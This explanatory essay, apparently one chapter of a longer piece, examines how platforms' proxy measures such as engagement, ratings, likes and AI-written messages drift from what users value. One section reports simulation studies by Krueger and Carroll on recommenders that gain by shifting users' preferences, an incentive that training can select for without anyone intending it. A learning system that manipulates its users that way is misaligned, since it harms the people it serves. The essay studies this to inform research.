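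To find the few niche lovers, the platform has to show niche items to many people who dislike them. Besbes and colleagues prove that when niche lovers are rare enough, the platform gets the most engagement by never showing niche items to anyone. How rare they must be depends on the platform's discount factor, which is the weight it gives to each occasion compared with the one before. With a discount factor of 0.99, their formulas imply that looking for niche lovers raises engagement only if more than about one in 160 users is a niche lover.

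The researchers compared this with a policy that shows each new user one item of each type and returns to popular items once the evidence suggests that the user doesn't love the niche ones. Most users who don't love niche items skip the first one, so the test is usually short. With a discount factor of 0.99, the policy lowers engagement by 0.12% and raises utility by 53.4%. A platform that counted only the present occasion would lose 10.6% of engagement and raise utility by 29.3%.

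The 53.4% is an average over all users, and nearly all of the gain goes to the few who love niche items. Everyone else is very slightly worse off. The percentage also depends on where the model sets zero, which Besbes and colleagues put at the average value of doing something else. If they had added 5 to the value of every option, including doing something else, users would have made the same choices and engagement would have been the same, but the utility gain would have been about 14.5%. More generally, a patient platform can give up almost no engagement and still obtain a gain in utility that does not shrink. Even this depends on a small group caring a great deal. In simulations with other distributions of taste, engagement and utility clearly conflicted only if strong enthusiasm for niche items was rare enough.

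Likes on a dating app don't show how strong a preference is. If Daniel likes one woman he would be quite pleased to meet and another he could happily marry, both likes count the same. If few men like a woman's profile, an app that ranks by likes may never show it to Daniel, and it then has no data on whether he would like her. Viewing time on a feed reveals more about the strength of a preference than a click does, but impulsive watching inflates it.

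### What Twitter's ranking showed people

Both models describe what could go wrong. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues studied what Twitter's ranking did in practice by asking people about tweets from their own feeds. At the time, Twitter ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying, retweeting or staying on a tweet for at least two minutes.

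In February 2023 the team recruited 806 American users through an online panel. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person. The team also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw both sets shuffled together. For each tweet, they reported what emotions the author expressed, how it made them feel, and whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it. Comparing the ranked tweets with recent ones from followed accounts helps separate the effect of the ranking from the effect of users' choices about whom to follow.

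The table shows the difference between the ranked and the recent tweets in standard deviations, where 0.2 is usually considered a small effect and 0.8 a large one.

| Outcome | Effect of Twitter's ranking |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by the author, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Partisanship of the tweet | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
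| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Reader's view of the opposing political side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants tweets like this | +0.06 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Overall, users slightly preferred the tweets that Twitter's ranking selected, but for political tweets they preferred the recent ones. The ranking must therefore have done better on other subjects, where engagement seems to have been a reasonable, if weak, guide to what users wanted. Twitter's internal tests had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed than with a chronological one, so for political tweets, what people did conflicted with what they said they wanted.

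The researchers also worked out what a feed ranked by stated preference would have looked like. They gave each tweet 1 point if the user wanted more like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if not, then kept the ten highest-scoring tweets from the 20 or so they had collected. This feed was bound to match what users said they wanted, since the researchers built it from those answers, but it also contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than Twitter's and left readers happier.

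The alternative had drawbacks too. It was less partisan almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side. It showed less hostility towards the reader's own side but about as much towards the other side. Readers' feelings about the two sides were not significantly different from those under Twitter's ranking. Breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets, instead of at random, avoided most of these drawbacks. With only 20 tweets per person to choose from, about half of them already selected for engagement, there may have been few civil tweets from the other side. Twitter could have chosen from a far larger pool.

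Some actions are better evidence of people's values than others. In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) about their basic values, such as tradition or caring for others, and used a language model to label the values expressed in the posts. Posts from accounts that people followed broadly matched their values, with an average rank correlation of 0.30 on a scale from −1 to 1. But the values in the posts that X's ranking promoted from among these correlated negatively with the users' own (−0.15). The mismatch was much larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a second study the Republican figure was slightly positive.

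The posts that people liked and reposted tended to fit their values, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. For replies, the correlation was about −0.07 among Democrats and 0.06 among Republicans, perhaps because people often reply in order to argue. In the code that Twitter published in 2023, a predicted reply could get up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suspect that this explains much of the mismatch, but they have not tested it experimentally. They analysed only 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people. Replies were 6.8% of all engagement, so the figures for replies may come from fewer than 100 cases.

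### Facebook counts comments as meaningful contact

Facebook had made a similar decision about comments in 2018. In *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here’s What’s Changing* (2018), Adam Mosseri, who ran the News Feed, Facebook's main page, described the aim as making the feed "more about connecting with people and less about consuming media in isolation". Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, told investors that the changes would lead to better long-term measures of wellbeing, as TheWrap reported in *Facebook CEO Mark Zuckerberg Says More Changes Are Coming to News Feed*. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result. When they did, the company presented this as a sign of success, according to Huddleston's *People Spend Less Time on Facebook After News Feed Changes* (2018).

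Facebook therefore gave up some of one proxy, viewing time, because it doubted that passive viewing was good for people. It then needed another proxy for meaningful contact. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal investigation based on internal documents, describe the points system that the company adopted under the name "meaningful social interactions":

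| Action | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, reshare without text, or reply to an invitation | 5 |
| Significant comment, message or reshare, or RSVP to an event | 30 |

Facebook then adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. Before this adjustment, a photograph of a friend's new baby with 200 likes and five long comments would earn 350 points, while a quarrel about a news story with 20 likes and 40 long comments would earn 1,220.

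In practice, posts that provoked arguments did well under Facebook's new ranking. In the autumn of 2018 Jonah Peretti, head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook about the success of a BuzzFeed post listing things that white people are guilty of saying. It had received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. Peretti wrote that the ranking wasn't rewarding content that led to meaningful interactions, and that his staff felt pressure to make bad content. He had a commercial interest, since BuzzFeed's traffic from all sources had fallen by 13% in the first half of the year. But Facebook's own data scientists reached a similar conclusion, writing that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares". Publishers and political parties were also changing what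 they posted. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the new ranking had led it to go from half negative posts to 80% negative.

The closest evidence of what users thought comes from surveys that Facebook ran repeatedly in the summer of 2018, in which many people felt that their feeds had got worse. Hagey and Horwitz do not report how many, or how those people would have answered under the old ranking, so the surveys cannot show how much of the decline the new ranking caused. The new ranking also had benefits. According to one memo, posts from close friends and relatives were more trustworthy, and users found them more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. In tests that August, the new ranking slowed the fall in comments and mostly increased the number of people using Facebook each day.

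The multipliers for friends and family may have brought the measure closer to the goal, while the large reward for comments and reshares of any kind moved it further away. Facebook's researchers thought the second did more harm than the first did good. In 2020, the company removed part of the reward for posts likely to travel through long chains of reshares, but only for civic and health information. Early tests had shown that false content spread less without that part of the reward. According to an internal memo from that April, Zuckerberg was unwilling to extend the change if it meant a significant loss of "meaningful social interactions", the same measure the change was meant to repair.

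Facebook replied in 2021 that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before it existed. That is a fair answer to the charge that its ranking divided society, but it has no bearing on whether comments were a good sign of meaningful contact. The company partly conceded this second point in August 2021, when it began to put less emphasis on predicted comments and shares for political posts. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that for sensitive subjects the downsides of relying on engagement had outweighed the benefits.

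### Experiments that changed people's feeds

Experiments have found little sign that people are better off when a platform stops ranking by engagement. If engagement were a very poor guide to value, the benefit should be clear. During the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta replaced some Facebook and Instagram users' ranked feeds with chronological ones. Those users spent less time on the platforms, and their political attitudes did not detectably change.

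In three later experiments, researchers also asked people about their wellbeing or experience. In the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to its ranked or chronological feed for about seven weeks (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). They analysed users separately according to which feed they had used before.

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used a browser extension to change what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X over six months around the 2024 election. They tested five alternatives to the platforms' rankings. Two moved constructive posts up the feed, and one of these also moved hostile posts down. Two others replaced political posts, one with posts that contradicted stereotypes about the parties and the other with posts likely to interest both sides. The fifth added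 news from reliable sources.

The third experiment took place on Bluesky, a smaller network that lets outsiders build their own feeds. A team led by William Brady assigned 2,000 users to one of three feeds for eight weeks (Northwestern University, *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*, 2026). One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, another showed them chronologically, and the third reduced the influence of extremely active users and toxic posts.

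| Experiment | New feed | Effect on use | What users reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauthier and colleagues | Ranked instead of chronological | Up by 0.14 standard deviations | No significant change in wellbeing |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Chronological instead of ranked | Down by 0.06 standard deviations, not significant at the 5% level | No significant change in wellbeing |
| Stray and colleagues | Five alternatives, taken together | Minutes a day: Facebook −0.37, Reddit −0.20, X +0.32 | Slightly worse experience (−0.038 standard deviations), no effect on wellbeing |
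| Northwestern University | Less toxic instead of engagement-ranked | No significant change in posting, liking or sharing | More enjoyment of Bluesky after the election |

On X, the ranked feed led people to use the platform more without making them detectably happier or unhappier. This supports neither the belief that engagement shows value nor the belief that engagement ranking makes people miserable. But wellbeing is a blunt measure because it also depends on health, work and family. A feed that gave people a few more enjoyable minutes a day could easily have no visible effect on it.

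A chronological feed is also a poor comparison. It ignores the misleading engagement data, but also the useful data, such as a user never finishing videos about golf. On X, people who switched to the chronological feed still saw accounts they had followed after the ranked feed suggested them. The experiments therefore do not show how people would fare with a feed ranked by what they value.

The rankings that Stray and colleagues tested were mainly meant to reduce hostility between Democrats and Republicans, rather than to show users what they value. They reduced hostility by a small amount, but users' reported experience also declined. Added news and posts that contradicted stereotypes accounted for most of that decline. Both often came from accounts that people did not follow, and may have displaced posts they would have liked. Moving constructive posts up and hostile ones down significantly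 reduced political hostility without a significant decline in experience.

On X, four of the five alternatives appeared to increase the time people spent there, though none had been designed to. This counts against the assumption that platforms already maximise viewing time. The published averages do not show whether people on X spent longer but enjoyed it less, as in the model of moreish content, because the questions about experience covered all three platforms together.

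Of the three experiments, only the Bluesky one found that people preferred a feed that did not rank by engagement. The reported advantage appeared only after the election, and the researchers describe the experience overall as comparable. Their engagement-ranked feed did not increase posting, liking or sharing. After the election, it showed people nearly 80% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed, but it may have been less effective at holding their attention than the systems that Facebook or X have refined over many years. The result suggests that a feed can be less toxic and at least as enjoyable, but it does not show how much engagement a large platform would lose by adopting one.

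### Survey answers are proxies too

Most of this evidence against engagement relies on surveys, and many economists trust choices more than survey answers because people give up nothing by answering. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that people's answers may not predict what they do, and that people may say what they think the researcher wants to hear. A participant who enjoys political quarrels might be embarrassed to ask for more of them, in which case embarrassment would account for some of the −0.18 in the Twitter audit. It is unlikely to account for all of it, because the same participants asked to see less from their political opponents, and most people wouldn't say that to look good.

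Survey results also conflict, because the surveys measure different things. Milli and colleagues asked whether people wanted more tweets like a particular one. Stray and colleagues asked about experiences over the previous two weeks, and found a slight decline in those but no change in wellbeing. A user might want each item in a feed and still regret the hour spent on the feed. Platforms that already use surveys in their rankings mostly ask about single items, so they could miss this problem, which Kleinberg and colleagues describe.

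Some recorded actions are more deliberate than others, which blurs the contrast between surveys and behaviour. People usually have time to think when they decide whom to follow, and in the study by Epstein and colleagues those decisions matched their stated values much better than their replies did. Choosing between feeds is also deliberate. When Gauthier and colleagues recruited their participants, 24% were using X's chronological feed, although the ranked one was the default. The other 76% may have preferred the ranked feed or never changed the setting.

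An experiment could separate these explanations by giving people each feed for a month, in random order, and then requiring them to choose one for the following month, with no default. Unlike a survey answer, their choice would have consequences, and they would make it when no next video was about to start. If most people chose the feed on which they had spent more time, that would be good evidence that viewing time reflects what they value. If many chose the other feed, that would show that some of the extra time was unwanted.

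## What happens to a measure when people change their behaviour in response?

People who answer a researcher's survey about their feed have little to gain by distorting their answers, because their income and relationships don't depend on them. On a working platform, a poor rating can keep a freelancer from getting the next job and a like can lead to a match, so people adjust the ratings, likes and messages they send once they know how others will use them. Some do this to deceive, which is the adversarial form of Goodhart's law, but a measure can lose much of its value even if everyone means well.

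### When a good message stops being good evidence

Economists call an action a signal if others use it to judge something they can't see. In Michael Spence's 1973 account, now the standard one, a signal is informative as long as it is harder to send for people who lack the quality it indicates. Writing to Ruth about the bridge in her third photograph takes a few minutes, and a man who is interested in her will spend them more readily than one who is writing to 50 women that evening.

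Suppose 100 men write to Ruth and 20 of them are seriously interested. Of those 20, 60% tailor the message to her profile, compared with 5% of the other 80. Ruth gets 16 tailored messages, 12 of them from serious men, so there is a 75% chance that the sender of a tailored message is serious. Then a chatbot cuts the work to a few seconds, and 90% of the serious men and 60% of the others send tailored messages. Ruth now gets 66 of them, and 18, or 27%, come from serious men. An app that counted tailored messages would record a roughly fourfold improvement, although the same 20 men are interested.

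A larger reward can have the same effect without any new technology. If the app starts moving men who send tailored messages up Ruth's list, the less interested men have more reason to spend the few minutes it takes to write one.

### Five stars for nearly everyone

Ratings show how this can happen without deception. In *Reputation Inflation*, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2020) studied a large online labour market where employers rate freelancers from one to five stars. The average rating rose from 3.74 at the start of 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016, and the share of contracts with a perfect rating rose from 33% to 85%. The increase could be due to better work, or to employers giving more stars for the same work.

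To separate the two, the researchers compared public scores with private scores that the platform collected from employers for a time and promised not to show to workers or other employers. Over nine months, the private scores fell, while the public scores for the same contracts rose slightly. About 15% of employers said privately that they would probably or definitely not hire the worker again, but fewer than 4% gave three stars or less in public. Of those who would definitely not rehire the worker, 28.4% gave four or more stars in public.

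The team also trained a model to predict stars from the wording of early reviews, then applied it to later ones. The wording improved much less than the ratings, though both should have improved equally if employers had only become happier. The researchers attribute more than half of the rise in ratings over six years to inflation. Employers who called work "terrible" gave it 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015. This method underestimates inflation if employers also became kinder in writing, and overestimates it if they began using words like "terrible" for smaller failings.

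After ten months, the platform started publishing averages of the private scores. It released them in batches, so a worker usually couldn't tell which employer had given which score. The scores began to rise immediately, though the tone of written reviews hardly changed. Workers had little chance of retaliating, so the most likely explanation is that employers didn't want to harm them. That reluctance raises scores, which can make employers more reluctant still. Four stars is a respectable score when a third of contracts earn five, but it puts a worker near the bottom when 85% do, so fewer employers are willing to give it.

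Ratings also rose in the four other marketplaces for which the researchers had data, including one for home rentals. Any of the five that measured success by average rating would have seen steady progress.

### Cover letters before and after ChatGPT

Cover letters became easy to write between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and April 2023, when Freelancer.com gave some paying members a button that writes an application from the job description and the worker's profile. Employers could not see who had used the button. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied about 61,000 coding jobs on the site, which received 2.7 million applications between January 2021 and July 2024.

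The researchers had a language model grade letters on nine criteria, such as whether the worker had read the details of the post and understood how complex the task was. Criteria about tailoring counted double, and a letter lost its points for tailoring if it was almost identical to another by the same worker. They also measured the time each worker took between opening the post and applying, which averaged about a minute and a half before ChatGPT. Workers wrote better letters when they took longer, so the letter was evidence of effort. This evidence was useful because hired workers who had taken longer were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating.

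| | Before ChatGPT | From late March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of a letter, out of 18 | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Cut in the worker's price that would raise the chance of being hired as much as a letter one standard deviation better | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Increase in a hired worker's chance of a five-star result with three more points for the letter | 4.7 percentage points | 0.8 percentage points, not significant |

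Letters written with the site's button scored 11.9 on average, and those that took longer scored slightly worse. Scores varied more than before, so the letters had not all become alike. Employers could still tell good letters from bad ones, but this no longer helped them predict who would do the job well.

The five-star result is itself a rating, so rating inflation could have weakened its link with the letter. But the time a worker spent on an application still predicted a five-star result almost as strongly as before, which suggests that the letter had changed more than the rating had. A comparison over time can't rule out other causes, though, because applications per job more than doubled and the jobs may have changed.

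*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) found a similar decline on the same site with a simpler measure, the overlap in keywords between letter and job post. After the button appeared, the correlation between overlap and getting a reply from the employer fell by 51%, and the correlation between overlap and getting an offer by 79%. Workers who used the button seem to have got more replies at first, but that estimate is uncertain and the advantage faded after two months. This pattern is consistent with an easily produced signal helping its early users until employers stop trusting it.

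Galdin and Silbert simulated the effect on who gets hired. They fitted a model of the market to data from before ChatGPT, then removed the letters, so that employers had to choose by price and by visible facts such as reputation. In the simulation, employers hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. Abler workers tended to have higher costs, so they were hired less often when price mattered more. Wages fell by 5%, which roughly compensated employers for the weaker hires.

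Nobody has observed that shift in hiring. The model infers ability from workers' prices and effort and assumes letters become worthless, but employers still gave them some weight in 2024. Cui and colleagues found that employers relied slightly more on workers' past reviews after the button appeared, with no change in overall hiring or job completion. Past reviews are harder to fake than letters, but they favour established workers, and rating inflation makes their star ratings less informative.

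Help with writing doesn't always destroy information. *Algorithmic writing assistance on jobseekers' resumes increases hires* (Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton, 2025) reports a field experiment with nearly half a million jobseekers, in which the help raised the chance of being hired by 8%, with no sign that employers were less satisfied afterwards. The software mostly corrected spelling and grammar. Correct spelling makes a résumé easier to read, but it was probably never strong evidence that someone had thought about a particular job. Galdin and Silbert's results fit this explanation, because employers before ChatGPT valued tailoring but put no detectable value on a letter's more general qualities.

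### More job posts but no more hires

Employers send signals too, since a long, specific job post suggests they are serious about hiring. In *Generative AI and labor market matching efficiency*, Wiles and Horton (2025) tested what happens when these posts become easy to write. According to an earlier draft of the paper, *More, but Worse* (Wiles and Horton, 2024), the experiment covered 181,962 employers who joined an online labour market in June and July 2023. The platform offered a random group of them a first draft of the job post, which a language model wrote from a sentence or two about the job. About three-quarters of the employers in this group who posted a job accepted the offer.

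MIT Sloan's *What can happen when employers use AI to write job posts* reports that employers who were offered AI help were 19% more likely to post a job and spent 44% less time writing, but their posts were 15% less likely to lead to a hire. These effects roughly cancelled out (1.19 × 0.85 ≈ 1.01), so the total number of hires did not detectably change.

Wiles and Horton give two reasons. Some of the extra posts came from employers who only wanted to see who was available. The drafts were also vaguer, asking for, say, an experienced software engineer where an employer might have named the programming languages needed. Without the tool, employers who spent longer on a post usually wrote a longer one and attracted more applicants. With it, the posts that had taken the least time attracted more applicants, so jobseekers could no longer judge how serious an employer was. Wiles and Horton estimate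 that jobseekers' losses per post were six times the value of the time employers saved.

This is stronger evidence than the comparison of cover letters over time, because access to the tool was random. A job board that judged the tool by the number of posts would have called it a success. It would have reached the same conclusion from the number of applications, since the earlier draft reports about 107,000 more of them, again with no more hires.

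### Likes, openers and conversations

A like on a dating app takes about a second, so it was never a strong signal of interest. A man who likes everyone misses no possible match, and he can choose later among the women who like him back. But if many men do this, a like means little to the woman who receives it, and she has to be choosier. Each man then gets fewer matches per like, which gives him a reason to like even more women. The app's ranking also gets worse, because if a man likes all 40 profiles he sees, his likes don't show which ones he prefers.

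*So, Who Likes You?*, a paper about a field experiment on a dating platform, describes a similar pattern with messages. Men send many of them, and most don't lead to matches. This doesn't show that the pattern has got worse over time. On CoupLink, the most recommended women readily liked men back, but their matches rarely led to messages. Nobody knows whether they liked men back so readily because it brought them more attention.

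AI-written text is now common in dating. The Star's *Is using AI in online dating helping or harming the search for love?* (2025) reported an early 2025 survey which found that 19% of dating-platform users in Germany had used AI to help word a chat. Blockchain Research Lab's *New Research on the Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that 26% of US singles have used AI for help with dating. The Next Web's *AI is writing your date's messages* puts the share at 49% among Gen Z daters, but this includes help with choosing photographs and writing profiles. It adds that Hinge, Bumble and Tinder's owner, Match Group, have no rule against AI-written messages.

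Blockchain Research Lab's article describes interviews that its co-founder Lennart Ante held with 45 dating app users. Of these, 23 had used AI for their messages and 22 had received such messages. Most of the senders said that AI helped them sound like themselves. One, who was not a native English speaker, wanted matches to judge her personality rather than her phrasing. For someone like her, AI may make messages better evidence, as the corrections did for résumés. The recipients felt deceived, and some had begun to test their matches with deliberate typos or slang. They also suspected people who simply wrote well. Some senders dreaded the first date, where they would have to be as witty as their messages without help. Interviews can show that these things happen, but not how often.

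Hinge (2025) found that a like with a comment was twice as likely to lead to a date as a like without one, so it created Convo Starters, an in-app feature that uses AI to suggest what to comment on. In early tests, people sent more comments, and 35% said they felt more confident about reaching out. Hinge did not report whether they went on more dates.

Hinge's tips on commenting may not have led to more dates, because people probably comment more often when they are keener. Suppose 20% of likes come with a comment and 2% of those lead to a date, compared with 1% of the rest. On average, 1.2% of likes lead to a date. Suppose the tips then double the share with comments to 40%. If the comments themselves cause the higher success rate, the average rises to 1.4%. If they only reflect keenness, the average stays at 1.2%, and the success rate of likes with comments falls from 2% to 1.5%. Hinge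 could find out which is closer by giving the tips to a random half of users and counting dates per user. A comment should remain better evidence of interest than it would if the app wrote it, because users still have to write it themselves.

Tinder's Sparks, which count users who have long back-and-forth conversations, are open to the same problem. A chatbot can write one person's messages in seconds, and two people who both use one could reach the threshold with little interest on either side. A company could go further and let software hold the first conversation without either person. Leshchikova, Kuskova and colleagues (2026), in *Two-sided receptivity to conversational AI agents in online dating*, asked 2,617 users of the dating platform Fledge.Love about this idea, among others, but measured attitudes rather than behaviour.

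The evidence from freelancing suggests that long conversations will become weaker evidence of interest as more people use AI to write them. This remains a prediction, because neither Tinder nor Hinge has published how the share of conversations that lead to a date has changed since these tools spread. The total number of dates could still rise if AI helps people continue conversations they would otherwise have dropped, but Sparks would be expected to rise faster. Agreeing to meet should lose less of its value as evidence of interest, because going on a date still takes an evening.

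### When the ranking changes its users

A system's results can also improve because the system has changed its users. Suppose engineers grade a feed on how well it predicts Daniel's clicks. Many of its predictions will be wrong while he likes a bit of everything, but nearly all of them will be right if the feed leads him to watch only cycling, even though the model is no better at prediction than before.

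In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger and colleagues (2020) define auto-induced distributional shift as a change in the data caused by an algorithm's own predictions or behaviour. The incentive to cause such a shift is hidden if the system behaves as though the incentive did not exist. For instance, a model that learns from one click at a time is not rewarded for making next month's clicks easier to predict. But if engineers run ten versions for six months each and keep the most accurate, they may select one that made its users more predictable, even if nobody intended this. Krueger and colleagues warn that changing the training method can expose a previously hidden incentive, and they study the problem with a simulated content recommender.

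In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll and colleagues (2022) ask how to judge a recommender when users' tastes depend on what it shows them. They compare an ordinary recommender with one that is penalised for shifting users' preferences. The table gives the value of each one's recommendations to simulated users, measured against three versions of their tastes.

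| Tastes used to judge the recommendations | No penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Those the users ended up with | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Those they started with | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Those they would have had after random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The recommender without the penalty did better when judged by the tastes users ended up with, but its recommendations were worth nothing when judged by the tastes they started with. A satisfaction survey at the end would therefore have favoured the system that had changed people the most. But the original tastes aren't always the right standard either. If Daniel learns to love jazz because a feed introduced him to it, he may be glad, and a penalty on every change in taste would discourage that too.

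Both papers use simulated users, so they show that a recommender could gain by changing people but not that any commercial one has. A platform can also shift its data without changing anyone's taste. If an app shows Daniel mostly hikers, most of the likes it records from him will be for hikers, whatever he thinks of everyone else. In Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X, the accounts that people still followed after leaving the ranked feed were a lasting effect of this kind. But following an account is weaker evidence than a change in taste, and the experiment did not test whether X's training had favoured that effect.

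A platform could test whether its rankings change users' tastes by randomly assigning users to different rankings for several months, then showing everyone the same varied feed and comparing what they choose. If the groups choose differently, the rankings probably changed what they want. To establish that the training rewarded this, engineers would also have to check whether the versions that changed users most tended to win the company's tests.

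## Does a platform profit from reaching its users' goal?

Most of the failures described so far could happen at a company that only wanted its users to succeed. Its engineers would still lack data on relationships, and its measures would still get worse as people responded to them. But a company might also keep a poor target because a better one would earn it less. Either way, the app would rank by likes or messages, so nobody can tell why from the ranking alone.

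The company's behaviour once it has a better measure would show whether the obstacle is measurement or money. If it is measurement, the company should adopt the measure when it becomes affordable, but if it is money, the company will leave the measure unused or use it only where that costs nothing.

Tinder is a partial case. Its Sparks measure relies on messages that had passed through its servers for years. In a letter published by the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2025), two senators point out that in 2016 Match Group obtained a patent on a recommendation system that used the number and duration of messages between matched users. Tinder made Sparks the objective of its ranking only in July 2026, and until then revenue was one of several objectives. Tinder therefore probably had something better than likes to work with before it adopted Sparks. But the patent doesn't establish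 that the system worked well, and Tinder's staff, who had no shared measure of success, may have neglected the idea rather than rejected it to protect revenue.

Both explanations can be true of the same company. Following up with users for a year costs money, and a company that expects no profit from the results has little reason to pay for it.

### Two lost customers

According to the usual argument, dating companies profit when matches fail. If Daniel and Ruth become a couple, they delete the app and the company loses two customers, but if they don't, both may keep paying.

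How much Tinder loses when Daniel and Ruth leave depends on how long they would otherwise have stayed. In the first quarter of 2026, Tinder earned an average of $17.56 a month from each paying user, according to Match Group. If Daniel and Ruth both pay, and each would have stayed another four months, their success costs Tinder about $140 in revenue. If Daniel was about to give up anyway, his departure costs Tinder almost nothing.

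Dating companies reply that success brings in new customers. On an earnings call in late 2025, transcribed by AlphaStreet, Match Group said that its business model "thrives when user outcomes improve", partly through word of mouth. If each new paying user also stays four months, Daniel and Ruth together need to bring in two new users to make up for the $140. That is plausible, since people still ask couples how they met years later, but Match Group gave no figure for how many customers a couple brings in.

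Users also leave when an app doesn't work for them. Someone who goes months without a date may cancel and tell friends that the app is useless. Umoh reports that Tinder lost 7% of its paying users in 2024. In early 2026 it had 5% fewer than a year earlier. Over the same year, the number of paying users on Hinge, which advertises itself as "designed to be deleted", grew by 15%, and Hinge earned $33.13 a month from each. People may well pay more for an app they expect to work. But Hinge may also attract keener or richer users, so its growth doesn't show that it produces more couples.

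Another, weaker reply is that new singles keep arriving, as people come of age or break up. Success therefore won't empty the app, but most of those people would have arrived whether or not Daniel and Ruth had met, so their fees don't replace the ones the couple stopped paying.

The replies show that a company can lose money both on users who make no progress and on users who succeed quickly. The most profitable user may be someone who has enough good conversations to stay hopeful but never meets anyone.

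### When a matchmaker gains by holding back

Wu, Zhang and Padmanabhan (2018), in *Matchmaker competition and technology provision*, model matchmakers that can offer more or less effective technology to customers who think ahead. They find that a matchmaker may choose less effective technology so that its customers stay longer and pay more fees.

In an invented example, 100 people pay a matchmaker $20 for a month, and those who don't find a partner pay for a second and final month. With weak technology, 40 of them find a partner in the first month, the other 60 pay again, and the matchmaker earns $3,200. With better technology, 70 find a partner in the first month, 30 pay again, and the matchmaker earns $2,600. The better technology raises revenue only if it attracts at least 24 more customers or lets the matchmaker charge nearly $25 a month.

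Wu and colleagues report that when customers value the service highly, a matchmaker with more power over prices provides worse technology, a result they call paradoxical. In the example, a matchmaker without serious rivals already has nearly everyone who wants a partner, so better technology would bring in few extra customers. It can also charge a high price for the weak technology, which increases what it earns from each customer who stays a second month.

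Competition usually reduces a firm's power over prices, so in this case it should help users. If the matchmaker in the example took 30 customers from a rival by using better technology, it would earn $3,380, more than it earned by holding back. However, Wu and colleagues also find that patient customers lead competing matchmakers to choose ineffective technology, likely because people who don't mind waiting won't switch for a quicker match. Network effects, which make a service more useful as more people use it, typically give the matchmaker a further reason to keep people, because each couple that leaves makes the service slightly worse for everyone else.

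Dating companies compete less than one might expect from the number of apps. Match Group owns Tinder, Hinge, OkCupid, Plenty of Fish and Match.com, so someone who gives up on Tinder and joins Hinge is still a Match Group customer.

The model identifies conditions under which a matchmaker would profit from holding back, but it doesn't show that any company does so. It also assumes that the matchmaker can predict which couples will last. A company that can't make that prediction can't profit from hiding it.

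### Popular users can raise both revenue and matches

Many dating companies earn their money before a match happens. *Popularity Bias in Online Dating Platforms*, by Musa Eren Çeldir, Soo-Haeng Cho and Elina Hwang, is a study of a South Korean platform where users pay to open a recommended profile and to send a first message, but not to accept one. The platform therefore earns as much from an unanswered message as from one that starts a relationship.

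*Essays on Contemporary Matching and Allocation Problems* (Çeldir, 2023) gives the full model and data. Users rated each other's attractiveness from one to five, and each extra point in a user's average rating was associated with 64% more recommendations.

In the model, the platform decides how often to show men popular women and how often to show them other women. Men then decide whether to write, knowing that popular women have better alternatives and turn more people down. The women accept or refuse. The two most important numbers are q, the extra value that any man gets from matching with a popular woman, and α, which measures, from 0 to 1, how much choosier popular women are. The table applies the model's formulas with q at 0.5, a negligible price for messages and no congestion.

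| Women shown | Men who write | Messages accepted | Recommendations that end in a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other women | 25% | 50% | 12.5% |
| Popular women, slightly choosier (α = 0.2) | 45% | 45% | 20.3% |
| Popular women, much choosier (α = 0.8) | 30% | 30% | 9.0% |

If popular women are only slightly choosier, showing them produces more messages and more matches, so a company that wanted only revenue and one that wanted only matches would both favour them. If they are much choosier, men still write to them more often than to other women, but fewer of the recommendations end in a match. With these values, the two companies would choose differently once α passes about 0.59. The company that wanted revenue would keep favouring popular women until α passed 2/(2q + 1), which here is 1, the highest value possible. Congestion makes both companies show popular women less, because women who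 receive many messages accept fewer of them.

Çeldir and his co-authors then simulated the platform over 15 months, using predictions of how its real users would behave. They compared lists that maximised paid actions, lists that maximised matches, and random lists.

| Lists chosen for | Men's messages | Matches from them | Popular women's share of lists | Women's messages | Matches from them | Popular men's share of lists |
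|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 561,462 | 81,295 | 69% | 99,870 | 44,793 | 68% |
| Matches | 453,686 | 111,845 | 52% | 97,799 | 45,443 | 66% |
| Neither (random) | 242,881 | 35,887 | 45% | 36,089 | 16,316 | 43% |

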